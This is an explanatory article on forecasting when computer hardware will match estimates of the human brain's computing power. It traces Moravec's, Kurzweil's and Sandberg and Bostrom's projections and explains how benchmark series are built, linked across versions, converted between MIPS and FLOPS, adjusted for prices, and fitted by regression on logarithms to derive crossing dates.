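# Projecting when computers match the human brain by regressing processor benchmarks on time

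## What the projection does and where it came from

Computers have become faster at a fairly regular pace for as long as people have built them. Since the 1970s, several researchers have used that regularity to estimate when a computer will carry out as many operations per second as a human brain. They collect speed measurements for machines built over many years, fit a line to them, and extend the line to find when it reaches an estimate for the brain. In perhaps the best-known example, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that a machine costing about $1,000 would reach that point in the 2020s.

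### Measuring speed

A benchmark is a fixed set of test programs whose running time on a machine is converted into a score. Every machine does the same work, so one that finishes in half the time gets twice the score. Dhrystone, an old benchmark, consists mostly of whole-number and text operations, while LINPACK solves large systems of linear equations. A processor can do well on one and poorly on the other, so a score measures performance on a particular kind of work.

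This literature often measures computer speed in MIPS or FLOPS. MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, counts the elementary commands that a processor executes, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a value from memory. FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, counts only arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, which is what weather models and physical simulations mostly need. There is no exact conversion between the two, because an early machine might need several instructions for one floating-point operation, while a later one can do several such operations at once. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, therefore warn that MIPS is an unreliable guide to numerical performance. Moravec's figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, equals 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second, but not necessarily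 10^14 FLOPS.

Dividing a machine's speed by its price, adjusted for inflation, gives its price-performance. Most of the famous charts plot this rather than speed alone.

These charts have a logarithmic vertical axis because computing speed has grown too much to show clearly on a linear one. On a linear chart one metre tall with 100 million MIPS at the top, a machine of a million MIPS would sit one centimetre above the bottom, and a machine of 1,000 MIPS would sit a hundredth of a millimetre above the bottom. Decades of progress would be too small to see. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the same metre divides into eight equal steps between 1 MIPS and 100 million MIPS, each a tenfold rise, or one order of magnitude.

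On a logarithmic scale, anything that grows by a constant percentage each year traces a straight line, and the whole method relies on this. A steeper line means faster growth. An upward bend means the growth rate is itself rising, which is how Moravec read his own chart. Forecasters usually give the slope as a doubling time or as a decade time, the number of years the trend takes to rise tenfold. A doubling time of 18 months is a decade time of about five years.

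Moore's law describes the density of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, though people often use the name for this line. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in the mid-1960s that this density was doubling every 12 months, and in the mid-1970s he revised the figure to about 24 months, according to the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). Smaller transistors made circuits faster because the electrons had less far to travel, but speed also depends on how designers use the transistors. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) mentions pipelining (starting on one instruction before the last has finished) and caching (keeping recently used data close to the processor) among the improvements that a transistor count doesn't include. It also traces the growth in speed per dollar back to the mechanical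 calculators of the 1890 US census, which had no transistors. So when the pace of Moore's law changes, the growth in benchmark scores need not change by the same amount.

### From a series of scores to a date

The method has three steps.

1. Gather a series: a score for each of many machines, with its year and usually its price.
2. Fit a line to the logarithm of the scores against date. Some authors do this by eye. Others use least squares, which picks the line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points add up to as little as possible.
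3. Choose a target, an estimate of the brain's speed in the same units, and find the year in which the line reaches it.

On the chart, the target is a horizontal line because brains do not get faster from year to year. The trend line slopes upward, and the crossing date is the year when it reaches the target.

The date projected from the figures in Moravec's paper depends on the assumed doubling time. He writes that $1,000 bought a low-end personal computer of 1 MIPS in 1990. His target of 100 million MIPS is eight orders of magnitude higher, or between 26 and 27 doublings. If the speed that $1,000 buys doubles every two years, it reaches the target in 2043. If it doubles every 18 months, the date is 2030, and if it doubles every year, 2016 or 2017. Moravec reports all three rates, for different periods: two years in the decades after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late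 1990s. He settled on "before 2030", which is a reasonable reading of the chart, but someone else with the same chart and target could have chosen a date a decade earlier or later.

The crossing date applies only to hardware, because none of the three steps involves the programs that the hardware would run. Anyone who wants a date for human-level AI has to add a premise connecting hardware to AI. Moravec added one, arguing that the performance of AI programs improves about as fast as researchers get better machines. In his 2008 article, Kurzweil treats enough processing power as necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and considers the software more important. Sandberg and Bostrom instead wanted to know when hardware could run an emulation, a one-to-one software model of a particular brain. Emulation would also require scanning that brain in great detail.

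### Whose computer, and at what price

A crossing date depends on whether the computer is the world's largest supercomputer, the best machine a project can buy with a fixed budget, such as $1 million, or a $1,000 personal computer. People discussing "when computers match the brain" easily switch from one of these to another, although the answers can be decades apart.

Moravec gives two dates, one for supercomputers and one for home computers. The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his target. He expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough, which puts the supercomputer date around 2008, about twenty years before his date for the home computer.

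As a rough rule, each tenfold cut in the budget delays the crossing by one decade time, the time computing per dollar takes to grow tenfold. The forecasts in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) fit this pattern. He expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to do so by 2030. The prices differ by four orders of magnitude and the dates by twenty years, or five years for each factor of ten. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec remembered the book's forecast as a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. At the book's pace, that tenfold difference in price shifts the date by five years.

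The rule holds only if a dollar buys the same amount of computing at every price and the price falls equally fast everywhere, but Sandberg and Bostrom found that it fell at different rates. The machines on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers had improved tenfold every 3.7 years since 1993, while MIPS per dollar across commercial computers had taken 5.6 years to do so. They thought this was probably because each supercomputer was also getting more processors. They therefore give two dates for every target. For a simulation of the brain's individual neurons and their electrical spikes, which they estimated would need 10^18 FLOPS, a project with $1 million could buy enough computing power in 2042 using ordinary computers, or in 2019 if supercomputer price-performance kept improving at the same rate. With $1 billion, the dates are 2023 and 2008. The four dates span 34 years,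 although they all use the same estimate of the computing power needed.

Which of these dates matters depends more on money than on chips. Moravec thought the supercomputer date mattered little for AI, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. He chose $1,000 as a rough price at which a humanlike machine would cost less than a human. In a reply to commentators on the paper, Moravec (1998) added that AI researchers could never have afforded a serious supercomputer, even by pooling decades of funding.

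The fixed-budget date has its own weakness, because budgets change. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter from his next book, Moravec describes how AI laboratories went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations at the end of that decade. Computing prices fell over the same years and the two effects cancelled, so the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout. A line showing how much computing power $1 million buys would have climbed steeply over the whole period and would have been a poor guide to how much AI researchers had.

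### A short history

By 1998, Moravec had been making such projections for more than twenty years. An early version is *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), an essay from his time at Stanford. He based the projection on the price of a transistor, which had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950, and set the target at a million times the power of a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time. He estimated that $1,000 would buy a small machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so $1 million would buy a thousand of them, about a thousandth of the power he needed. He then assumed that the cost of computing would fall by a factor of 100 in the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and by the usual factor of ten in the five years after that. That thousandfold drop would put human equivalence within reach of a $1 million budget in about 1986.

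That date depended on the supposed burst as much as on the trend. At the steady historical rate, $1 million would have bought only a tenth of the necessary power by 1986, and all of it in 1991. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that even a billion times the existing power might not be enough with the ideas of the time. He thought the computers of 1976 might be enough if somebody programmed them well enough, but allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

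A later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), plots machines and animals on the same logarithmic axes. A pocket calculator is near the bottom of the chart, below a sponge and a slug. The Cray supercomputer is close to a bee, and humans are several orders of magnitude above both.

Moravec's 2004 recollections also explain how the subject came to centre on the $1,000 computer. In 1974 he had imagined an Apollo-scale effort to wire together a million microprocessors in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade no such programme was in sight, and he thought instead of a supercomputer in about twenty years, given the sort of money that weapons laboratories spent. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he worked out when the computing power would become cheap, which gave a still later date.

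*Mind Children* set out the argument at book length, with a new estimate of the brain's computing power, which Moravec scaled up from the retina. The 1998 paper raised that estimate tenfold and plotted some 150 machines, from 1900 to 1997, by how many MIPS $1,000 would buy. Moravec read the trend off this chart and did not report a fitted equation or a margin of error.

Kurzweil brought the picture to a much larger public. His version plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, again by speed per $1,000, and he too saw a curve that bends upward. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gives a formula for the curve and uses it to predict that $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second, his figure for one human brain, around 2023. The 2008 magazine article has a target twice as high but a date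 three years earlier, around 2020. The discrepancy is small for this subject, but a higher target on the same curve should give a later date.

Sandberg and Bostrom made the projection more statistical by using least squares to fit straight lines to the logarithms of price and performance data that John McCallum had compiled. They estimated that MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to many random resamples of the data. The interval covers only uncertainty in the line's slope. The date when computers match the brain also depends on how much computing the brain is estimated to require and on whether the trend continues. Sandberg and Bostrom also replaced the single target with several, ranging from coarse models of brain regions to models of individual molecules.

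People still redraw the chart. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, extends Kurzweil's series to 2023. An investor's blog post, *the moores law update for 128 years* (2024), has a version in which computation per dollar rises by a factor of 10^21.

However, the charts are not all separate evidence. In *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compared four long-run series. Three measured MIPS or something close to it, and these agreed fairly well, with price-performance rising tenfold every five to six years since the 1940s. But two of those three, one by the economist William Nordhaus and one by Muehlhauser and Rieber, drew largely on Moravec's data. AI Impacts put checking Moravec's numbers first on its list of further work.

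## Building a benchmark series that spans decades

Nordhaus had doubts about Moravec's numbers before AI Impacts did. He used them as the starting point for his own history of computing speed, but complained in *The Progress of Computing* (2002) that they had little documentation and that some were inaccurate. He set out to check all of them against original sources.

No single test has run on every machine since 1900, so the collector has to convert results from many tests to one scale. A bad conversion factor raises or lowers the figures for all the machines of a period together, which tilts the fitted line however many machines there are. This is more serious than a wrong figure for one machine, which does little harm in a series of 150.

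### The main collections

In the chart caption *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), Moravec credits a computer architecture class at New York University with the 1987 to 1994 data in his series.

Much of the data on early electronic computers comes from Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who published figures in the 1960s for 225 machines available between 1944 and 1963 and another 63 from the next four years. Derek Jones explains in *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), on his blog The Shape of Code, that Knight recorded cost as the number of seconds of computer time a dollar would rent, because most customers rented computer time then. John McCallum's list, *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, has separate columns for MIPS, LINPACK, several versions of the SPEC benchmark and some older measures.

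*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices. Nordhaus used US Army technical manuals for 1945 to 1961, Knight's estimates up to 1966 and McCallum's list up to 2003, and rated the later machines himself. His figures from before 1945 are much weaker. He had data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the prices and speeds reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates of an early machine's speed could differ by a factor of three. His evidence on the abacus includes a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a Japanese champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator.

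These collections overlap a good deal. According to AI Impacts, Muehlhauser and Rieber got Moravec's data by extending an earlier series by Koh and Magee to 2014. The source list for Kurzweil's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing*, also includes Moravec's machine data. McCallum's list seems to be independent of Moravec, but both Nordhaus in 2007 and Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008 relied on it, so their results are not independent of each other.

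Two other collections come from organisations that run or oversee the tests. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of computer makers, publishes results from its own benchmark, mostly for servers. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on LINPACK. The list has used the same test since 1993, so its scores need no conversion, but it doesn't include prices. Nordhaus also suspected that the builders of these supercomputers had tuned them to the test.

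### One scale for adding machines and microprocessors

To compare machines that have no test in common, Nordhaus adapted a formula of Moravec's that needs only a machine's basic specifications. The 2002 version is:

computer power = 0.05 × [6 + log₂(memory) + word length] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The first bracket is roughly the amount of information, in bits, that the machine handles in one operation. It grows with the machine's memory and with its word length, the number of bits it processes at once. The second bracket is the average time per operation, in seconds, for a workload with seven additions to every multiplication. The factor of 0.05 is meant to align the result with modern benchmarks. Nordhaus called the result "units of computer power", and other versions of his work call it "standardized operations per second". A million of these units are meant to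 equal 1 MIPS.

Nordhaus illustrates the formula with a machine that does 20 million additions per second, takes five times as long to multiply, and has 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory. He rates it at one million units, but the formula as printed gives about 31 million. The two agree if the result is divided by 32, the number of bits in a standard word, so he probably left that step out. Using the printed formula for a whole series would not change its slope. But because the brain estimate is an absolute number, the crossing date would come about eight years earlier if performance grows tenfold every 5.6 years. AI Impacts noticed a similar problem in his 2001 chart, whose vertical axis seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude.

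For machines from the 1980s onwards, Nordhaus could use benchmark results. Many of these are labelled MIPS, although testers did not count instructions to get them. By convention, the VAX 11/780 minicomputer was rated at exactly 1 MIPS. To rate another machine, testers ran Dhrystone on it and divided the score by the VAX's, which was 1,657 or 1,758 depending on the version of the test.

Sandberg criticised the use of MIPS in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), ten years before his own roadmap, because the figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the processor's architecture. Processors with a small set of simple instructions have to execute more instructions to do the same work than those with a large set of complex ones. A literal count would therefore overstate their relative performance, as Nordhaus (2001) explains in an early draft of *The Progress of Computing*. Sandberg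 thought MIPS was adequate for comparing similar machines running similar programs. He accepted it for other comparisons because he knew of nothing better and the estimates were only accurate to an order of magnitude.

Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as a convenient common notation. His figures for recent machines came from benchmark suites, which he converted at fixed rates: one point counted as 1 MIPS on the 1992 version of SPEC, 40 MIPS on the 1995 version, and 0.66 MIPS on MacBench, a test for Apple computers. He wrote that the suites usually agreed to within a factor of two. This largely answers the point about architecture, since a benchmark measures how long the work takes, not how many instructions it uses. His rate for the 1992 version of SPEC also follows from how SPEC defined those scores, as multiples of the VAX's speed.

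In a series that covers many orders of magnitude, a factor-of-two error is harmless if it affects all the machines equally, but it matters more if it affects only the old ones. Suppose a series rises by four orders of magnitude in 20 years, a decade time of five years. If a conversion makes the oldest machines look twice as fast as they were, the rise shrinks to 3.7 orders of magnitude and the decade time becomes 5.4 years. A target five orders of magnitude above the newest machine is then 27 years away instead of 25.

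Nordhaus tested for this kind of drift in two ways. In the first, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. Putting the times into Moravec's formula made the machine 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion in the chained series. The two figures are close given that the series links several different measures, but the test only checks addition and multiplication.

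Nordhaus's index agreed less well in the other comparison, with WorldBench, a test based on ordinary office and home programs. He joined several versions of WorldBench into one series for 1992 to 2002. Performance per dollar rose by 68% a year on WorldBench and by 86% a year on his index. The two samples contained different machines, which may explain part of the gap. These rates imply a tenfold improvement every 4.4 and 3.7 years, respectively. Over the eight orders of magnitude that Moravec's $1,000 computer had to gain, the difference comes to almost six years.

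### Linking versions of the same benchmark

SPEC revises its test programs every few years, and each version has its own reference machine, so the scores start again on a new scale. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, collected the results since 1995. For the integer speed test, which uses programs that work mainly with whole numbers, they found these ranges:

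| SPEC version | Lowest score | Highest score | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.06 | 46.6 | 548 |
| 2000 | 93.7 | 3,108 | 1,374 |
| 2006 | 1.00 | 84.1 | 9,285 |
| 2017 | 1.00 | 12.4 | 4,144 |

Someone who plotted these numbers without converting them would conclude that computers had become slower since 2000. To join two versions, a researcher does the following:

1. Find machines that have results on both versions. There are usually some, because testers go on using the old version for a while after the new one comes out.
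2. Use these machines to work out how scores on one version relate to scores on the other.
3. Apply that relationship to all the machines that have only one of the two scores, then repeat the process for the next pair of versions.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, usually linked two benchmarks through a single machine. A Cisco server scored 9.86 on the 2017 integer speed test and 83 on the 2006 one, so they divided every 2017 score by 9.86 and multiplied it by 83. A machine with twice the Cisco's score on the 2017 test therefore also gets twice its score, 166, on the 2006 scale. This method is easy to follow, but any peculiarity of that one server affects every later machine in the series. It also isn't always clear that the same machine was used in both tests. One of the Sun servers ran a different operating system in each.

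Using many machines with scores on both versions is safer. Derek Jones (2026), in *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s*, fits a regression to these paired results and uses it to predict scores on one version from scores on the other. He notes that this works only if the two sets of scores correlate strongly. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using the pairs. The simpler one multiplies every old score by the geometric mean of the ratios of new to old scores. The other uses a regression to let the ratio vary with the machine's old score and with features such as its clock frequency and number of cores (the separate processing units on one chip).

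Wang and colleagues judged each method by how much of the variation in the actual new scores it explained. From 1995 to 2000 the regression explained 89% and the constant factor 78%, and from 2000 to 2006 the figures were 74% and 70%. From 2006 to 2017 the constant factor did slightly better, with 82.5% against 80%. They chose the constant factor because it was much less work. Random scatter around it is a minor concern because it mostly averages out over thousands of machines. But the regression's advantage in the earlier transitions suggests that fast and slow machines needed different conversion factors, in which case using one factor for all of them causes errors that do not average out.

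SPEC states that there is no formula for converting results between its 2000 and 2006 versions, because they are different products. Coyle and Hampton acknowledge this and call their converted scores estimates. They expect the problem to be worse the further apart the versions are. Newer tests use memory more heavily, and the gap between an old machine and a new one would probably be smaller on the older, lighter programs. If so, a series converted back to the 1992 scale overstates how much faster machines have become at running the 1992 programs.

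Another problem, visible in the table, is that nearly nine in ten of the results come from the last two versions. Least squares gives every result the same weight, so a line fitted to all of them mostly describes the period since 2006.

SPEC also publishes two kinds of score. A speed score measures how quickly a machine finishes one task, and a rate score measures how much work it gets through when it runs many copies of a task at once. On a machine with a single core, the two scores differ by a fixed multiple. With more cores they diverge, and Coyle and Hampton found that rate scores kept rising at their old pace for about ten years after speed scores slowed. Anyone comparing a computer with a brain has to choose between the two. Brain estimates usually count all the operations happening at once in different places, which is closer to what a rate score measures.

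### How one program can distort a score

A SPEC score is the geometric mean of a machine's results on the programs in the suite, which limits the influence of each program but does not remove it. The 2006 integer suite has twelve programs. If one ran a hundred times faster and the other eleven stayed the same, the score would rise by 47%, about three years of progress at the growth rate Jones found for that suite.

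Libquantum, a program that simulates a quantum computer, caused trouble. It spends much of its time in a loop that a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, can optimise. With a setting called automatic parallelisation, the compiler can divide this work among several cores, so a test of how fast a machine does one task also rewards it for having more cores. Wang and colleagues found that libquantum scores varied more than those of any other program in the suite and had the largest effect on the overall score, although the machines with the best libquantum results were not necessarily the best overall. SPEC dropped libquantum from the 2017 version, and Wang and colleagues think this was probably because companies could have exploited it to improve their rankings.

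They also tried to measure how much automatic parallelisation raises the overall score. In a regression on the number of cores and this setting, machines that used it scored about nine times as high. This almost certainly exaggerates its effect, because the regression has no term for date and the setting became more common over time, until 99.93% of the machines in the 2017 results used it. The ninefold difference therefore includes much of the ordinary progress between older and newer machines. Still, some of the growth in SPEC scores does come from better compilers. Whether to count that growth depends on what the projection is for. A brain emulation would benefit from a compiler that speeds up programs in general, but not from one that only speeds up particular benchmarks such as libquantum.

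### From MIPS to FLOPS

Most of the long series are in MIPS, while many brain estimates are in FLOPS, so a projection often also has to convert between the two. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the relationship from machines that had both figures. The logarithms of the two figures had a correlation of 0.79, and in the best fit FLOPS rose as MIPS to the power of 0.89. With that exponent, a machine with ten times the MIPS has about 7.8 times the FLOPS.

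Sandberg and Bostrom considered the link between MIPS and FLOPS fairly robust. But both measures rose enormously over the decades, and any two quantities that do so will correlate, even if one is a poor guide to the other among machines of the same year. The exponent relating them was also unstable. In five-year windows between 1970 and 2000, the more reliable values were all close to 1, and they rose between 1986 and 1995. Cheap computers seemed to gain FLOPS slightly faster than MIPS, and expensive ones more slowly, although few machines had data on price and both speeds. Sandberg and Bostrom chose 0.8 as a cautious value for their forecasts.

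The constant in the conversion is a bigger problem than the exponent. Sandberg and Bostrom found that it varied by at least two orders of magnitude, so two machines with the same MIPS rating could differ a hundredfold in FLOPS. They also avoided the conversion by using only machines with LINPACK results, and got a decade time of 7.7 years for LINPACK performance per dollar, against 5.6 years for MIPS per dollar. The LINPACK data were noisier, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years, but that interval still lies entirely above the one for MIPS.

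### Which machines to include

William Hertling, a software engineer and science fiction writer, showed by accident how much the estimated growth rate depends on the choice of machines. Some fellow writers had told him that processors were improving more slowly than before, and Hertling (2013) checked this against a table of MIPS ratings on Wikipedia. The ratings grew by only 9% a year from 2008 to 2013. He then noticed that the table left out a server chip, the Intel Xeon X5675, which he put at twice the speed of the table's last entry. With the Xeon as the end point, growth from 2008 to 2012 was 31% a year. He also calculated that the total computing power of the devices he owned had grown by 51% a year from 2008 to 2013.

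These rates correspond to decade times of about 27, 8.5 and 5.6 years. The first two differ because each rests on a single machine at either end of a short period. Replacing the last machine with one twice as fast would have raised the five-year rate from 9% to about 25%, and the rest of the increase comes from dating the Xeon a year earlier. The third figure isn't directly comparable, because Hertling had a laptop and a smartphone in 2008 but also a tablet in 2013, so part of the growth comes from the extra device. Some of his ratings were also approximate, because he had to convert them from another benchmark or use the figure for a similar processor.

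Hertling had a reason for counting only his own machines. In an earlier post, he argued that a technology takes off when ordinary people have hardware that can run it, because thousands of them can then work on it. On that view, supercomputers and server chips are irrelevant. The same post gives a growth rate of 47% a year from 1996 to 2011. That rate again comes from just two processors, but over 15 years a twofold error in the figure for one of them changes the rate by only about seven percentage points.

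An average over thousands of machines avoids the odd end point, but it can change because different people are buying or testing computers. PassMark, a company whose customers run its test on their own PCs and send in the scores, has published yearly averages since 2004. Notebookcheck (2025) reported that the averages fell for the first time in early 2025, by 0.5% for desktops and 3.4% for laptops. They had risen by 9.5% and 13.9% the year before, according to Club386's *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years* (2025).

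PassMark compared about six weeks of 2025 with all of 2024, so this does not establish a fall for the whole year. With some 25,000 laptops in the new sample, the laptop fall is probably not due to chance, though the smaller desktop fall might be. The falls could easily reflect a change in who ran the test or what they had bought. PC Perspective's *PassMark Measures A Drop In Average PC Performance For The First Time* (2025) suggests that people were choosing cheaper machines, but adds that the published averages don't include the processor models that would settle the question. The chart also combines results from seven versions of the test, as TechSpot's *PassMark records first-ever decline in CPU performance* (2025) notes. New processors from Intel and AMD were mostly beating their predecessors at the time, so the average could fall while performance at the top rose.

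The best value on sale each year is usually more relevant to a crossing date than the average, since anyone buying hardware to match a brain would look for the best deal. The choice affects the slope as well as the date, because the gap between the average and the best changes over time. Moravec observed that the spread of his data narrowed in the 1990s, probably because competition was driving poor performers off the market. As the spread narrows, the average catches up with the best, and a line through all the machines is too steep. Adding cheap but weak machines to a sample has the opposite effect. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that home computers might explain the slow growth they found for the 1970s and 1980s.

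Picking only the cheapest machine also tends to pick out mistakes. One mistakenly low price hardly affects an average, but in a series of record lows it becomes the data point for its year. Wikipedia used to have a table of the lowest cost of a billion FLOPS in each year. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 entry and failed. The entry was more than ten times cheaper than the prices they could find.

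### Prices and inflation

Price-performance also depends on what the price includes. According to Nordhaus, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 in late 2005, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. Dividing speed by the price of the chip gives a figure almost four times as high as dividing it by the price of the computer. The gap has grown over time because a modern computer includes much besides computation. Nordhaus estimated that if computation made up all of a computer's price in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005, leaving out the rest would shorten the decade time from about 5.1 years to 4.8.

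Joining a series of chip prices to a series of computer prices creates a jump where they meet. Coyle and Hampton used chip prices to continue Nordhaus's work, so they warn that their series is not directly comparable with his. They took their prices from websites that collect them from online shops or visitors, and averaged the prices where the sites disagreed. For a system with several chips, they multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips, which they thought probably overstated the total.

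Adjusting for inflation is simpler. The researcher converts every price into the dollars of one year with a general price index, which raises the prices of old computers relative to new ones and makes the trend steeper. The index has to cover the whole economy or all consumer goods, because an index of computer prices would remove the fall in price that the series is meant to measure. With inflation at 3% a year, growth of 40% a year in unadjusted dollars becomes 44%, and the decade time falls from 6.8 years to 6.3.

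Nordhaus also measured the cost of computing against wages, which rose faster than prices in general. Between 1850 and 2006, computing became about 7 trillion times cheaper in constant dollars but 73 trillion times cheaper relative to an hour of work. Wages are arguably the better measure for Moravec's comparison between the price of a machine and the cost of a human.

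## Fitting the line and solving for the date

Once every score is on one scale and every price is in the dollars of the same year, the rest is arithmetic. The usual model is

log₁₀(y) = a + bt + error

where y is a machine's score, or its score per dollar, and t is its date. The logarithm counts orders of magnitude: it is 0 for a score of 1, 2 for a score of 100 and 6 for a score of a million. The slope b is therefore the number of orders of magnitude the line rises each year, and the intercept a is the line's height when t is zero. The error is the vertical gap between a machine and the line. Without the logarithm, the same line is the exponential curve y = 10^a × 10^(bt).

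### What least squares does

Suppose three machines scored 1 in 2000, 20 in 2005 and 100 in 2010. Their base-10 logarithms are 0, 1.3 and 2. Least squares finds the a and b that give the smallest sum of squared errors. Here b is 0.2, and the line gives scores of 1.26 in 2000, 12.6 in 2005 and 126 in 2010. The middle machine is 59% above the line and the other two are 21% below it.

If t counts years from 2000, a is 0.1, the logarithm of 1.26. If t is the calendar year, a is −399.9, the height of the line in the year 0. Both versions describe the same line, but the first is easier to interpret. Sandberg and Bostrom count from 2007 or 2008 for the same reason.

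The formula for the slope is

b = Σ(t − mean t)(log₁₀ y − mean log₁₀ y) ÷ Σ(t − mean t)²

where Σ means adding up over all the machines. A machine's influence on the slope depends on how far its date is from the average date. In the example, the 2005 machine has no influence on the slope at all: it could have scored 2 or 200 and b would still be 0.2. Errors in the scores of the oldest and newest machines therefore do the most damage.

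The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes taking logarithms as standard for positive quantities with a few very large values, and benchmark scores are an extreme case. In a fit to the raw scores, a 10% error on a machine of 100 million MIPS would count for more than predicting zero for a 1,000-MIPS machine. With logarithms, a machine with twice the score the line predicts adds the same amount to the sum of squared errors whether it dates from 1950 or 2000, and one with ten times the predicted score adds eleven times as much.

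A regression on logarithms estimates the geometric mean, as Munroe, Newton and Shah (2026) point out in *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias*. The fitted line therefore runs below the ordinary average, which a few very good machines pull up. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) derives a correction for normally distributed errors that multiplies the line by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in natural logarithms. If one standard deviation is a factor of two, the ordinary average is 27% above the line. At a decade time of 5.6 years, it reaches any target about seven months before the line does. A crossing date rarely needs this correction, since a buyer can choose a machine that is better than average. A machine with twice the line's performance per dollar reaches the target 1.7 years before the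 line does.

### Four ways to state the same slope

The slope b converts into the other growth measures as follows:

- annual growth = 10^b − 1
- doubling time = 0.301 ÷ b, because 0.301 is the logarithm of 2
- decade time D = 1 ÷ b

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), for example, fitted a line to the computing power that chess programs used between 1957 and 2019. The slope was 0.14, and since 10^0.14 is 1.38, computing power grew 38% a year, which gives a decade time (the time to grow tenfold) of 7.1 years.

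In a more recent fit, the research group Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. On the fitted line, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year. The actual growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year, so the fitted rate describes neither period well.

| Series | Source | Slope b | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) | Decade time (years) |
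|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS per machine | Sandberg and Bostrom | 0.141 | 38% | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| MIPS per dollar | Sandberg and Bostrom | 0.179 | 51% | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| LINPACK speed per dollar | Sandberg and Bostrom | 0.130 | 35% | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| LINPACK speed, Top500 machines | Sandberg and Bostrom | 0.270 | 86% | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | Epoch AI | 0.173 | 49% | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| SPEC integer score, 2017 version | The Shape of Code | 0.043 | 10.5% | 6.9 | 23 |

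The first two rows differ because of prices. The logarithm of MIPS per dollar is the logarithm of MIPS minus the logarithm of the price, so the slopes subtract in the same way. If both fits used the same machines, the gap between their slopes means the typical price fell by about 8% a year.

Natural logarithms are a common source of mistakes. With them, the slope for MIPS per dollar is 0.41 instead of 0.18. For slow growth, a natural-log slope is nearly the same as the growth rate, so 0.02 means about 2% a year. Computing grows too fast for this approximation, and a slope of 0.41 means growth of 51% a year, not 41%.

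Some decade times don't come from a regression. For the series by Muehlhauser and Rieber, AI Impacts divided 74 years by the rise over that period, 14.2 orders of magnitude, to get 5.2 years. Like Hertling's growth rates, this figure depends entirely on the first and last points of the series.

### From the line to a date

The line reaches a target C when a + bt equals log₁₀ C. Solving for t gives the crossing date:

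t* = (log₁₀ C − a) ÷ b

The same formula is easier to use in terms of the decade time:

t* = t₀ + D × log₁₀(C ÷ y₀)

Here y₀ is the height of the line in a reference year t₀. The logarithm is the number of orders of magnitude remaining, and each takes D years.

If y is performance per dollar, a project with a budget of B dollars can buy B × y, so C ÷ B replaces C. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, looks for the crossing this way and credits the idea to the philosopher Toby Ord. Only the ratio of target to budget matters, so either a brain estimate that is ten times too low or a budget that is ten times too high makes the date D years too early.

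This holds however far away the target is. An error in the decade time, D, is instead multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude remaining. If there are eight, as in Moravec's projection from 1990, adding one year to D delays the crossing by eight years.

The same rule applies to other changes in the computing power an emulation needs. As Sandberg notes, an emulation that runs slower than real time needs proportionally less computing power, so one that runs at a tenth of normal speed becomes possible D years earlier. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses (connections between neurons) as a human, or three orders of magnitude fewer, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect a mouse emulation to be possible 19 years before a human one on ordinary computers.

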